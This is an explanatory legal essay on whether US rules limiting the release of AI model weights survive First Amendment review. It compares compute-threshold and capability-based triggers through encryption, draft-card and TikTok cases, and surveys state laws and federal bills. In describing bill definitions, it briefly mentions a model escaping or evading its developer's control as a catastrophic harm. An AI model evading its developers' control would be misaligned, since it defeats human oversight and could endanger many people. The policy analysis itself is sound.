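# Compute thresholds and capability triggers for AI weight release rules under the First Amendment

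## Weight release, code as speech, and the tests courts apply

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In a weight release, a developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model. A law that restricts such releases has to define the models it covers, and can base the definition on the size of the training run or on what tests show the finished model can do. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and publishing weights may count as speech, so the choice of definition could decide whether a court upholds the law. No American court appears to have ruled on a weight release restriction of either kind. Lawyers reason by analogy from rulings on other subjects, including encryption software,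 draft cards and a video app.

### What a release allows

Model weights are much harder to read than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes a typical model as billions of parameters in a file of several gigabytes, which even a skilled engineer cannot understand by reading. Engineers find out what a model does by running it or by analyzing the parameters with heavy computation. Anyone who knows a little Python, however, can understand the source code for a small model almost at once. Weights are also only one part of an AI system. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, list them alongside computing hardware, training data, source code, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and several other components, each of which a developer can publish or keep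 private.

Most people who use AI never handle the weights. They send questions over the internet to a company's servers and get answers back. Because the company keeps the weights, it can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, fix a flaw for every user at once, or shut the model down. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines without the company's cooperation or monitoring. They can also train it further, including to answer questions its maker had trained it to refuse.

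This freedom has both good and harmful uses. Nobel and colleagues cite Meta's open model Llama 3.1, which diagnosed complex hospital cases about as well as leading proprietary systems and which a hospital can use without sending patient data elsewhere. They also cite WormGPT, which criminals built on the open model GPT-J to write malware and phishing emails.

Developers cannot recall model weights once they are public. Nobel and colleagues note that developers also cannot patch or update the copies, enforce safeguards on them or prevent harmful uses. Neither a safer new version nor a fine removes the copies people already have. Legislators who worry about release therefore tend to want a rule that applies before publication. Such a rule raises a legal problem, because American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid speech in advance or require permission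 for it.

### One statute, written two ways

Suppose Congress wants to stop the spread of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. It could enact this sentence:

> No release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Or it could enact this one:

> No release of a model found able to give material help in making a biological weapon.

The first version uses a compute trigger. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written in FLOP, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. (A cost trigger works the same way with dollars.) An official can apply this version from the developer's records of its hardware and training time, without testing the model.

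The second version uses a capability trigger. To apply it, someone has to test the model, look at what it produces and judge whether the help it gave was "material".

The two sentences would forbid the release of different models. The compute version would forbid releasing an enormous model even if its developer had removed the biology from its training data. The capability version would forbid releasing a small specialist model that was good at designing viruses, which the compute version would allow.

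The two versions also look different under the First Amendment. The compute version mentions no subject matter, while the capability version names one and applies according to the information the model can convey. But one can also describe the capability version as a rule about what software does, much as a rule about lock picks concerns what lock picks do. Courts faced the same difficulty over encryption in the 1990s.

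### Bernstein and Junger

American export rules at that time treated encryption software as a security matter because foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their messages from US intelligence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper and in source code that took up fewer than four printed pages. He later added instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish, officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license for the paper, the code and the instructions. He sued, and in June 1995 they gave up their claim over the paper. Posting the code online counted as export because a foreigner might download it. The rules exempted printed code but not the same code on a floppy disk.

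Snuffle was partly a political argument. The rules covered encryption but left out one-way hash functions, which are publicly available routines that turn an input into a fixed-size output and are very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, because a programmer can easily build an encryption system out of a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. The code he submitted omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one. Snuffle was therefore unusually well suited to supporting the claim that code is speech, but it is a poor analogy for a finished AI model.

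Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein in the trial court against the State Department's rules. After President Clinton moved the licensing to the Commerce Department, she ruled against the replacement rules too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* dates the last of these rulings to August 25, 1997. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed it in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

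Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. Cryptographers write it to state an idea precisely enough for colleagues to test. The government had argued that source code can also control a computer, and that its rules reached only that function. A declaration in the record said that the National Security Agency wanted encryption software "controlled for export solely on the basis of what it does". Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until a compiler program translates it into object code, the 0s and 1s that a processor executes, so people write source code partly for other people to read. She added that if any functionality were enough to cancel protection, the government could require a license for spoken words once computers could respond to them.

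The holding was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" that grew out of it. The panel struck down the rules because they required a license before publication, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. It added that much software surely is not expressive. It declined to decide whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral, the question that separates the two versions of the hypothetical statute. In a footnote, it expressed no opinion on machine-readable code, since Snuffle involved no object code and the record contained nothing about expressive uses of it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that the Ninth Circuit determined object code not to be protected expression, but the court left that question open. Judge Patel had thought object code was protected language too, as Rozenshtein recounts.

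Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He considered encryption source code a building tool, closer to conduct than to speech, and believed that the overwhelming majority of people who obtained it wanted to protect their messages and had no interest in discussing it. He accepted that Bernstein used code expressively and might win a claim limited to his own case. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the deciding vote, wrote separately that he saw the validity of Nelson's view and that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

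On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its May opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* in a one-paragraph order, after most of the court's active judges had voted to rehear the appeal before a larger panel. The larger panel never ruled. Bernstein's victory on appeal therefore binds no court, though other judges have borrowed from the opinion's reasoning, including those who decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about DVD-decryption software.

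Peter Junger's case produced a ruling that still stands. Junger taught law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department how it classified his material. Officials answered that four of his five programs fell under the export controls. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a license, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled software. The trial judge upheld the rules because he considered encryption source code inherently functional, reasoning that people export it to transfer a function and only rarely to communicate an idea.

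In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. What the code can do still matters later, when a judge weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The court pointed to intermediate scrutiny for that weighing and said that national security can outweigh speech interests, but it did not say which side should win. The government had amended its rules while the appeal was pending, so the court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new ones.

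The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that the reasoning in *Junger* covers far too much. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Kerr imagines someone explaining a new padlock by handing it over for inspection. The padlock is then the best means of conveying information about itself, and the same is true of every other object. The objection has force against the single sentence in which the court stated its holding, but less against the evidence in *Bernstein* that cryptographers wrote source code for each other to read.

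Both courts left open whether object code is protected speech, and that question matters most for weights. Like object code, weights are used by machines and not read by people. But weights come out of training, whereas a compiler produces object code from source code that a programmer wrote. Rozenshtein concludes that distributing weights is generally not protected speech. Mark and Scher think courts will probably agree, though they expect the algorithms behind a model to be protected. Both views are predictions, because the holding in *Junger* covers only source code.

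### The order of the questions

A judge hearing a challenge to either version of the statute would first ask whether the First Amendment applies. If releasing weights is not speech, and the law does not burden speech in some other way, the government needs little more than a rational reason for it. The line is unclear even to the U.S. Supreme Court. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Court heard a challenge to the law that required the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it shut out of the country. The justices said they had no clear framework for laws that regulate non-expressive activity but heavily burden speakers, and they assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They also urged caution in applying old rules to new technologies "with transformative capabilities".

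Lower courts have had to be more definite. In February 2026, the Third Circuit said in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for 3D-printed guns, that purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use falls outside the First Amendment. The losing side petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court for review in August (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the justices have since told New Jersey to respond.

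If the law does burden speech, the judge next asks whether it is content-based or content-neutral. Under the modern definition, from *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message. A law whose text looks neutral is also content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or adopted it out of disagreement with the message. A content-neutral law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to what the speech says. A ban on loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral, while a ban on loudspeakers that discuss the mayor is content-based.

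Some laws instead single out speakers, by size or by name. A speaker-based law gets strict scrutiny only when its preference for some speakers reflects a preference for what they say. The TikTok statute was clearly speaker-based, since it named one company. The Supreme Court declined to apply strict scrutiny because the government was worried about a special characteristic of the company, the Chinese state's access to the data of its 170 million American users, and not about the videos. The compute version of the hypothetical statute is speaker-based in a weaker sense, since only developers with a great deal of hardware can cross 10^26 operations.

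Whether a law is content-based largely determines the level of scrutiny, meaning how strictly the judge requires the government to justify the law. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, under which they are presumed unconstitutional and the government must prove that they serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, under which the interest must be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, but the appeals court in the TikTok litigation assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law.

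The remaining question is tailoring, or how closely the law's coverage matches the harm it is meant to prevent. Intermediate scrutiny gives a legislature some room for error. In the TikTok case, the U.S. Supreme Court said it would not override the government's judgment on a neutral law that rested on reasonable findings and substantial evidence, and it rejected the complaint that Congress had left similar risks elsewhere untouched. But the government does need evidence. The *Junger* court, quoting an earlier Supreme Court cable television decision, said that the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule must relieve them in a direct and material way. Strict scrutiny leaves little room for error, and a challenger who can name a workable, less restrictive rule will probably win.

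### Draft cards and the O'Brien test

Many laws regulate conduct but incidentally restrict speech. The U.S. Supreme Court set the test for these laws in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). On March 31, 1966, David O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration certificates in front of a crowd on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. O'Brien told the jury that he wanted other people to reconsider their views on the draft and the armed forces. Congress had made it a crime in 1965 to knowingly destroy or mutilate a certificate, and the jury convicted him.

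Chief Justice Earl Warren assumed for argument's sake that the burning was expressive enough to bring in the First Amendment. A law that restricts speech only incidentally is still valid, he wrote, if it meets four conditions:

1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
2. The rule furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
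4. The incidental limit on speech is no greater than the interest requires.

The draft-card law met all of them. Congress has the power to raise armies. It had a substantial interest in keeping the cards in existence, because a card proved that its holder had registered, helped him deal with his local draft board, reminded him to report a change of address and made forgeries easier to trace. The interest had nothing to do with protest, since a man who burned his card alone in his kitchen broke the same law. And the law prohibited destroying cards and nothing else, which left O'Brien free to denounce the war in any other way he liked. (Later decisions have relaxed the fourth condition into the rule against burdening substantially more speech than necessary.)

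O'Brien also argued that Congress had meant to silence protesters, and some of the legislative record supported him. A Senate committee had complained of "defiant destruction" of cards by "dissident persons". Warren refused to strike down an otherwise valid law merely for what a few legislators had said about it. That refusal would help defenders of the compute version if its sponsors had spent the floor debate talking about biological weapons, though the second part of the *Reed* definition makes it less certain how much.

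The third condition matters most. Warren contrasted O'Brien's case with *Stromberg v. California* (1931), in which the Court struck down part of a law against displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organized government. A red flag could cause the supposed harm only through its message, whereas burning a draft card removed a record from the draft system, whatever its owner meant by it.

The Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* shows that calling an activity "conduct" does little to protect a law from First Amendment scrutiny when the activity consists of talking. Colorado defended its ban on conversion therapy as a rule of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, and two lower courts agreed. The counselor who sued only talked with her clients and, as the Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains, used no medication or physical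 intervention. The justices held, eight to one, that the ban as applied to her regulated speech by content and viewpoint and was subject to strict scrutiny, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026).

A weight release is hard to classify as either conduct, like burning a draft card, or speech, like a counselor's conversation. It looks like conduct because the publisher hands over a working machine. But if the model then helps someone make a weapon by answering questions, the danger comes from words that a person reads and acts on, and the capability version of the statute singles out models for that reason.

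## How American laws and bills define the models they cover

No American statute in force appears to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights because of the model's size or test results. The state laws now in force use training compute to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report accidents. Provisions for blocking a release appear mostly in bills that have not become law, and those bills usually combine a compute threshold with a finding of danger. Hardly anyone has proposed blocking releases based on compute alone or capability alone.

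| Instrument | Date and status | Trigger | What it requires or forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports |
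| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended 2026; takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| Export rule on model weights | January 2025; rescinded May 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, unpublished weights only | License to send weights abroad |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost, then unreasonable risk of critical harm | Ban on release |
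| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced September 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | No deployment without government testing |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, then a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Reports; temporary orders against deployment |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported September 2026; no text published at that point | "Most advanced" models, then a judgment that one is unsafe | Power to block release |
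| Anthropic's draft bill | Reported October 2026; under revision | Reportedly 10^25 FLOP, then imminent risk of mass harm | Limited power to block release or use |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Frontier models that fail federal standards or pose immediate danger | Power to block release |
| MONITOR Act | Announced December 2026 | Advanced models | Approval before release |

### Reports and published plans

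Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, introduced the 10^26 figure to American rules. The order's main definition was based on capability. It covered large general-purpose models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, even if the developer had added safeguards. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the order used a compute threshold instead, requiring companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report on the training, their security measures, who held the weights and the results of safety tests, but they could still publish the weights.

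The lower figure for biology makes it harder to argue that a compute trigger ignores subject matter. Suppose a developer trained two models with 10^24 operations each, one on English text and the other on DNA sequences. Only the DNA model would have needed a report, because of what its training data were about. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, apparently before anyone had challenged that distinction in court.

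The order's general compute threshold remained in use after the order ended. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a report about it when deploying it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This definition affects what goes into the plan but not which models the law covers, and a developer that finds such a risk may still publish the weights.

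The one indirect limit on releasing weights comes from SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the plans they publish. A company that promises to withhold the weights of any model above a certain danger level could face a penalty if it then releases them. But the company chose that restriction itself, and can rewrite the plan if it publishes its reasons.

New York came closer to a ban. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amended act drops the prohibition, adopts California's 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, and gives developers 72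 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### An export rule with an exemption for published weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, with exceptions for American firms and firms from some allied countries. The rule exempted published weights, so a company could post a model online without a license even if sending the same model privately to a data center overseas could have required one.

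The 2025 rule's exemption was the reverse of the encryption rules that Bernstein and Junger fought, which treated posting code online as an export. The exemption avoided the most obvious First Amendment challenge, but it also meant that the rule did nothing about the danger of open release.

A clause on fine-tuning dealt with companies that start from a published model and keep their improved version private. Enough additional training could make the new weights subject to the license requirement, even though the original was publicly available. Without a clause like this, a company could have avoided the requirement for most of its work by starting from a public model.

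On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The idea of using export law has survived. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

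### SB 1047 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

California's SB 1047 would have restricted weight releases directly. Until 2027, it would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, calculated from average cloud prices when training began. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state body could have changed the compute figure from 2027 onward.

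Because the bill covered only models that met both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, falling prices would have gradually reduced the number of models it covered. A training run that cost $110 million one year might cost $80 million the next, and the later developer would then have been exempt even though its model was just as capable and took as many FLOP to train.

Developers could still legally release a model that crossed those thresholds, but the bill prohibited them from making a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Early versions of the bill used the term "hazardous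 capability" for a model's capacity to enable harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Legislators later replaced that term with critical harm and unreasonable risk.

That change matters for open weights because a model's risk depends on how the developer makes it available as well as on what it can do. A company's safeguards might keep the risk reasonable while the weights stay on its own servers, but not after it releases them. SB 1047 addressed this by extending the prohibition to derivatives, including copies that someone else had modified using less compute than the fine-tuning threshold. Under the bill, a developer could have been allowed to sell a model as an online service but not to publish its weights.

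Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk without needing a license, and the state attorney general could have sued afterward. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting among other things that it focused on the most expensive models and could miss smaller, specialized ones that were just as dangerous.

The federal bill closest to a pure compute trigger is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose systems cross a compute threshold would have to join a Department of Energy testing program before putting those systems on the market, with steep daily fines for violations. The threshold is 10^26 operations. The bill would make release conditional on taking part in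 government tests, whereas the compute version of the hypothetical statute would ban large models outright. A developer that refused to take part could not release even a harmless model.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed federal text is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four co-sponsors on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the two had released earlier that summer. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists the bill as H.R. 9925 and its last action as referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

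The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Executive Order 14110 used the same phrase. The model must also be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A small specialist model that is good at designing viruses would fall outside the bill because it is both too small and not general.

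Above the compute line the bill sorts developers by money, measured over the previous three years and including affiliated companies:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

A developer must meet both conditions to enter a tier. A laboratory that had raised and spent $3 billion but earned almost nothing would be in neither tier, however powerful its model. Large developers must publish and follow a risk plan, as in California, and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones must also hire a licensed outside evaluator to assess whether the expected benefits of their models outweigh the catastrophic risks.

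The bill covers weight releases. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits posting weights for download. The definition of a substantial modification also mentions "releasing a model weight", so a company that published the weights of a model it had previously offered only online might have to issue a new report on its risks, though the report would not prevent the release.

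An emergency order could. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's deployment of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power reaches every developer above 10^26 operations, including those too small or too poor for the money tiers. A typical case might run as follows:

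1. An outside evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and refers it to the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
3. The Secretary makes the full written finding and issues a final order, which expires after 90 days. Renewal requires a fresh finding.
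4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

A provisional order followed immediately by one final order would hold back a release for 135 days. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime. An order issued even a day after a model's weights were released would come too late.

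The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives help that is "not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

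That last definition could be disputed for open weights. A government lawyer could argue that the risk begins on the day of publication because a release can't be undone. The developer's lawyer would answer that no attack is impending and that a terrorist, if one ever tried, might need a year to learn how to use the model. The government has the better argument on the text alone, because "impending" describes the risk and not the attack. Judges who are wary of prior restraints might still demand more.

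The treatment of public information is a second difficulty. The definition counts only help that is "not publicly available", which suggests that a developer could defend a release by pointing to a rival's open model that already gives the same help. But a separate exception for information the model outputs applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a library book, so a rival's model would not count. Developers often want to release weights because similar ones are already public, so this conflict could decide real cases. Applying these provisions would also require officials to compare what a model tells its users with what they could read elsewhere, which supports the argument that the rule is content-based.

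A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 compute threshold and the money thresholds by regulation to account for improvements in algorithms and hardware, but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the compute threshold.

As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, keeps a federal power to block dangerous models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

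### Drafts from the fall of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a narrower bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the terms from a confidential copy that Politico obtained. The government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act names.

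The draft's compute threshold is reportedly 10^25 operations, the same one the EU's AI Act uses to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities. The draft would therefore cover more models than the FRONTIER Act, but it would give the government fewer grounds to stop one. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on, but after the criticism the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

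Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the terms as of mid-September, when the senators had published no text. Developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The government could therefore stop a weight release under the plan, but the negotiators were still discussing how much power it should have and had not settled what finding would be enough to block a release.

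The SAFE AI Act has gone further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service, the text of a discussion draft on December 2. Hashim and colleagues describe two ways in which it would stop a release:

- **Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could halt a model almost as soon as the law passed. Jacobs described this authority, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), as meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".
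- **Safety standards.** Government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before deployment against federal standards, and the Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

A developer planning to publish weights in the first year and a half would therefore mainly face the risk of an emergency order. The draft also treats compute differently from the other bills. Officials could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is one of the main inputs, so the government could limit how much a company uses, as well as select models for testing based on the amount.

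Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the following day. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials do nothing, the developer has to wait, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it can publish. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. When Conner wrote in October, the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the system covered.

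None of these bills has become law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

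## Two views on which weights' legal status matters more than the trigger

If one of these bills became law and a developer challenged it, the government's lawyers would probably rather defend the compute threshold, which doesn't depend on subject matter, than the finding of danger. That ranking assumes that the First Amendment gives weights some protection but allows neutral rules about them. Two other views, both predictions from analogy, reject this assumption. Several scholars think that publishing weights is usually not speech, in which case Congress could use either trigger. Michel Paradis, a partner at the law firm Steptoe and a lecturer at Columbia Law School, thinks that a language model's weights are speech in the fullest sense, and that a rule about size would be harder to defend than a rule about danger.

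### Weights as instructions to a machine

Rozenshtein argues that code is speech only when people use it much as they use words, equations or musical notation, so that its role in communication outweighs its role in running a machine. He admits that this is a spectrum with no clear dividing line, but he places weights well toward the functional end because people load them into computers to run a model on an input and rarely send them to each other to express an idea.

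Scientific data is the hardest comparison for Rozenshtein. The First Amendment may protect publishing a seismograph's raw output, even though nobody learns much by reading it, and weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of their training text. He answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not as a description of the world.

In June 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no person writes weights, since an automated process produces them, and that no person can read them. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power just to begin working out what happens inside a medium-sized model. The three conclude that weights fail both parts of a Supreme Court test for expressive conduct, which asks whether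 someone means to convey a particular message and whether the audience is likely to understand it.

A challenger could reply that a law against releasing a model because of what it might tell people is a law against speech. To answer this objection, Salib and colleagues argue that a model's outputs are not usually anyone's expression either. ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about. Developers build these systems to produce text on nearly anything, including opinions that neither the company nor the user holds.

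In the conference presentation *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion about weights but give outputs more protection. They classify publishing weights as conduct because weights are mainly functional and people do not use them to communicate, but they accept that people may have a right to receive what a model produces. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable operational assets that someone might steal or misuse. That adds little to their argument, since unreleased films can also be stolen and are still protected speech.

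If these scholars are right, both versions of the hypothetical statute would need only a rational justification. Congress could choose a threshold of 10^26 operations because it is easy to check, or a biology test because it tracks the danger more closely. A judge would have little reason under the First Amendment to prefer one over the other.

### The exceptions they accept

None of them thinks the government has unlimited power over AI models. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on sharing weights could violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He compares it to a ban on selling a video game, which would be unconstitutional even though the game's object code, in his view, is not speech. He also accepts that someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation, and that the First Amendment would then apply. But the government could still win under the *O'Brien* test, as it did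 against the man who burned his draft card.

Salib and colleagues add that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. They also think a safety law could fail if officials rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them, or deliberately set standards that no model could meet. A strict standard set in good faith would not have this problem, even if no current model met it. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

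The exception for users could turn out to be large. Rozenshtein plays it down because most people use models through a company's servers and never need the weights, but the government can cut off that access too. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Someone running a downloaded model would have kept access. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, objected that restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns as the old encryption controls. Commerce lifted the order on June 30, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, apparently before any court had ruled on that objection.

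Some people also need the weights because a hosted service cannot do what they want, such as a novelist whose subject the company's filters block or a researcher who wants to study the model itself. Salib and colleagues describe general AI systems as tools for expression, which get weaker protection than speech. That protection can still be enough to defeat a law. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, although ink and paper are not speech.

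### Weights as pure speech

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues the opposite, starting from a distinction between algorithms and data. When someone types a question, algorithms convert the words into numbers, combine them repeatedly with the model's weights and choose likely words for the answer. The algorithms are instructions, which courts have generally let governments restrict under the *O'Brien* test. Paradis cites appeals court decisions on instructions for tax evasion, drug manufacture and murder for hire.

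In Paradis's account, weights are data that the algorithms work on, and a language model's weights encode patterns from an enormous collection of human writing, all of which was speech. People also chose what to include and how much to emphasize it. Paradis, who wrote part of a doctoral thesis on such choices, rejects the picture of a "mindless robot eating the internet". A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Chinese developers remove politically unwelcome material from their training data because it affects a model's answers. He argues that if the training data is speech and choosing it is an expressive act, the model deserves at least as much protection as its parts.

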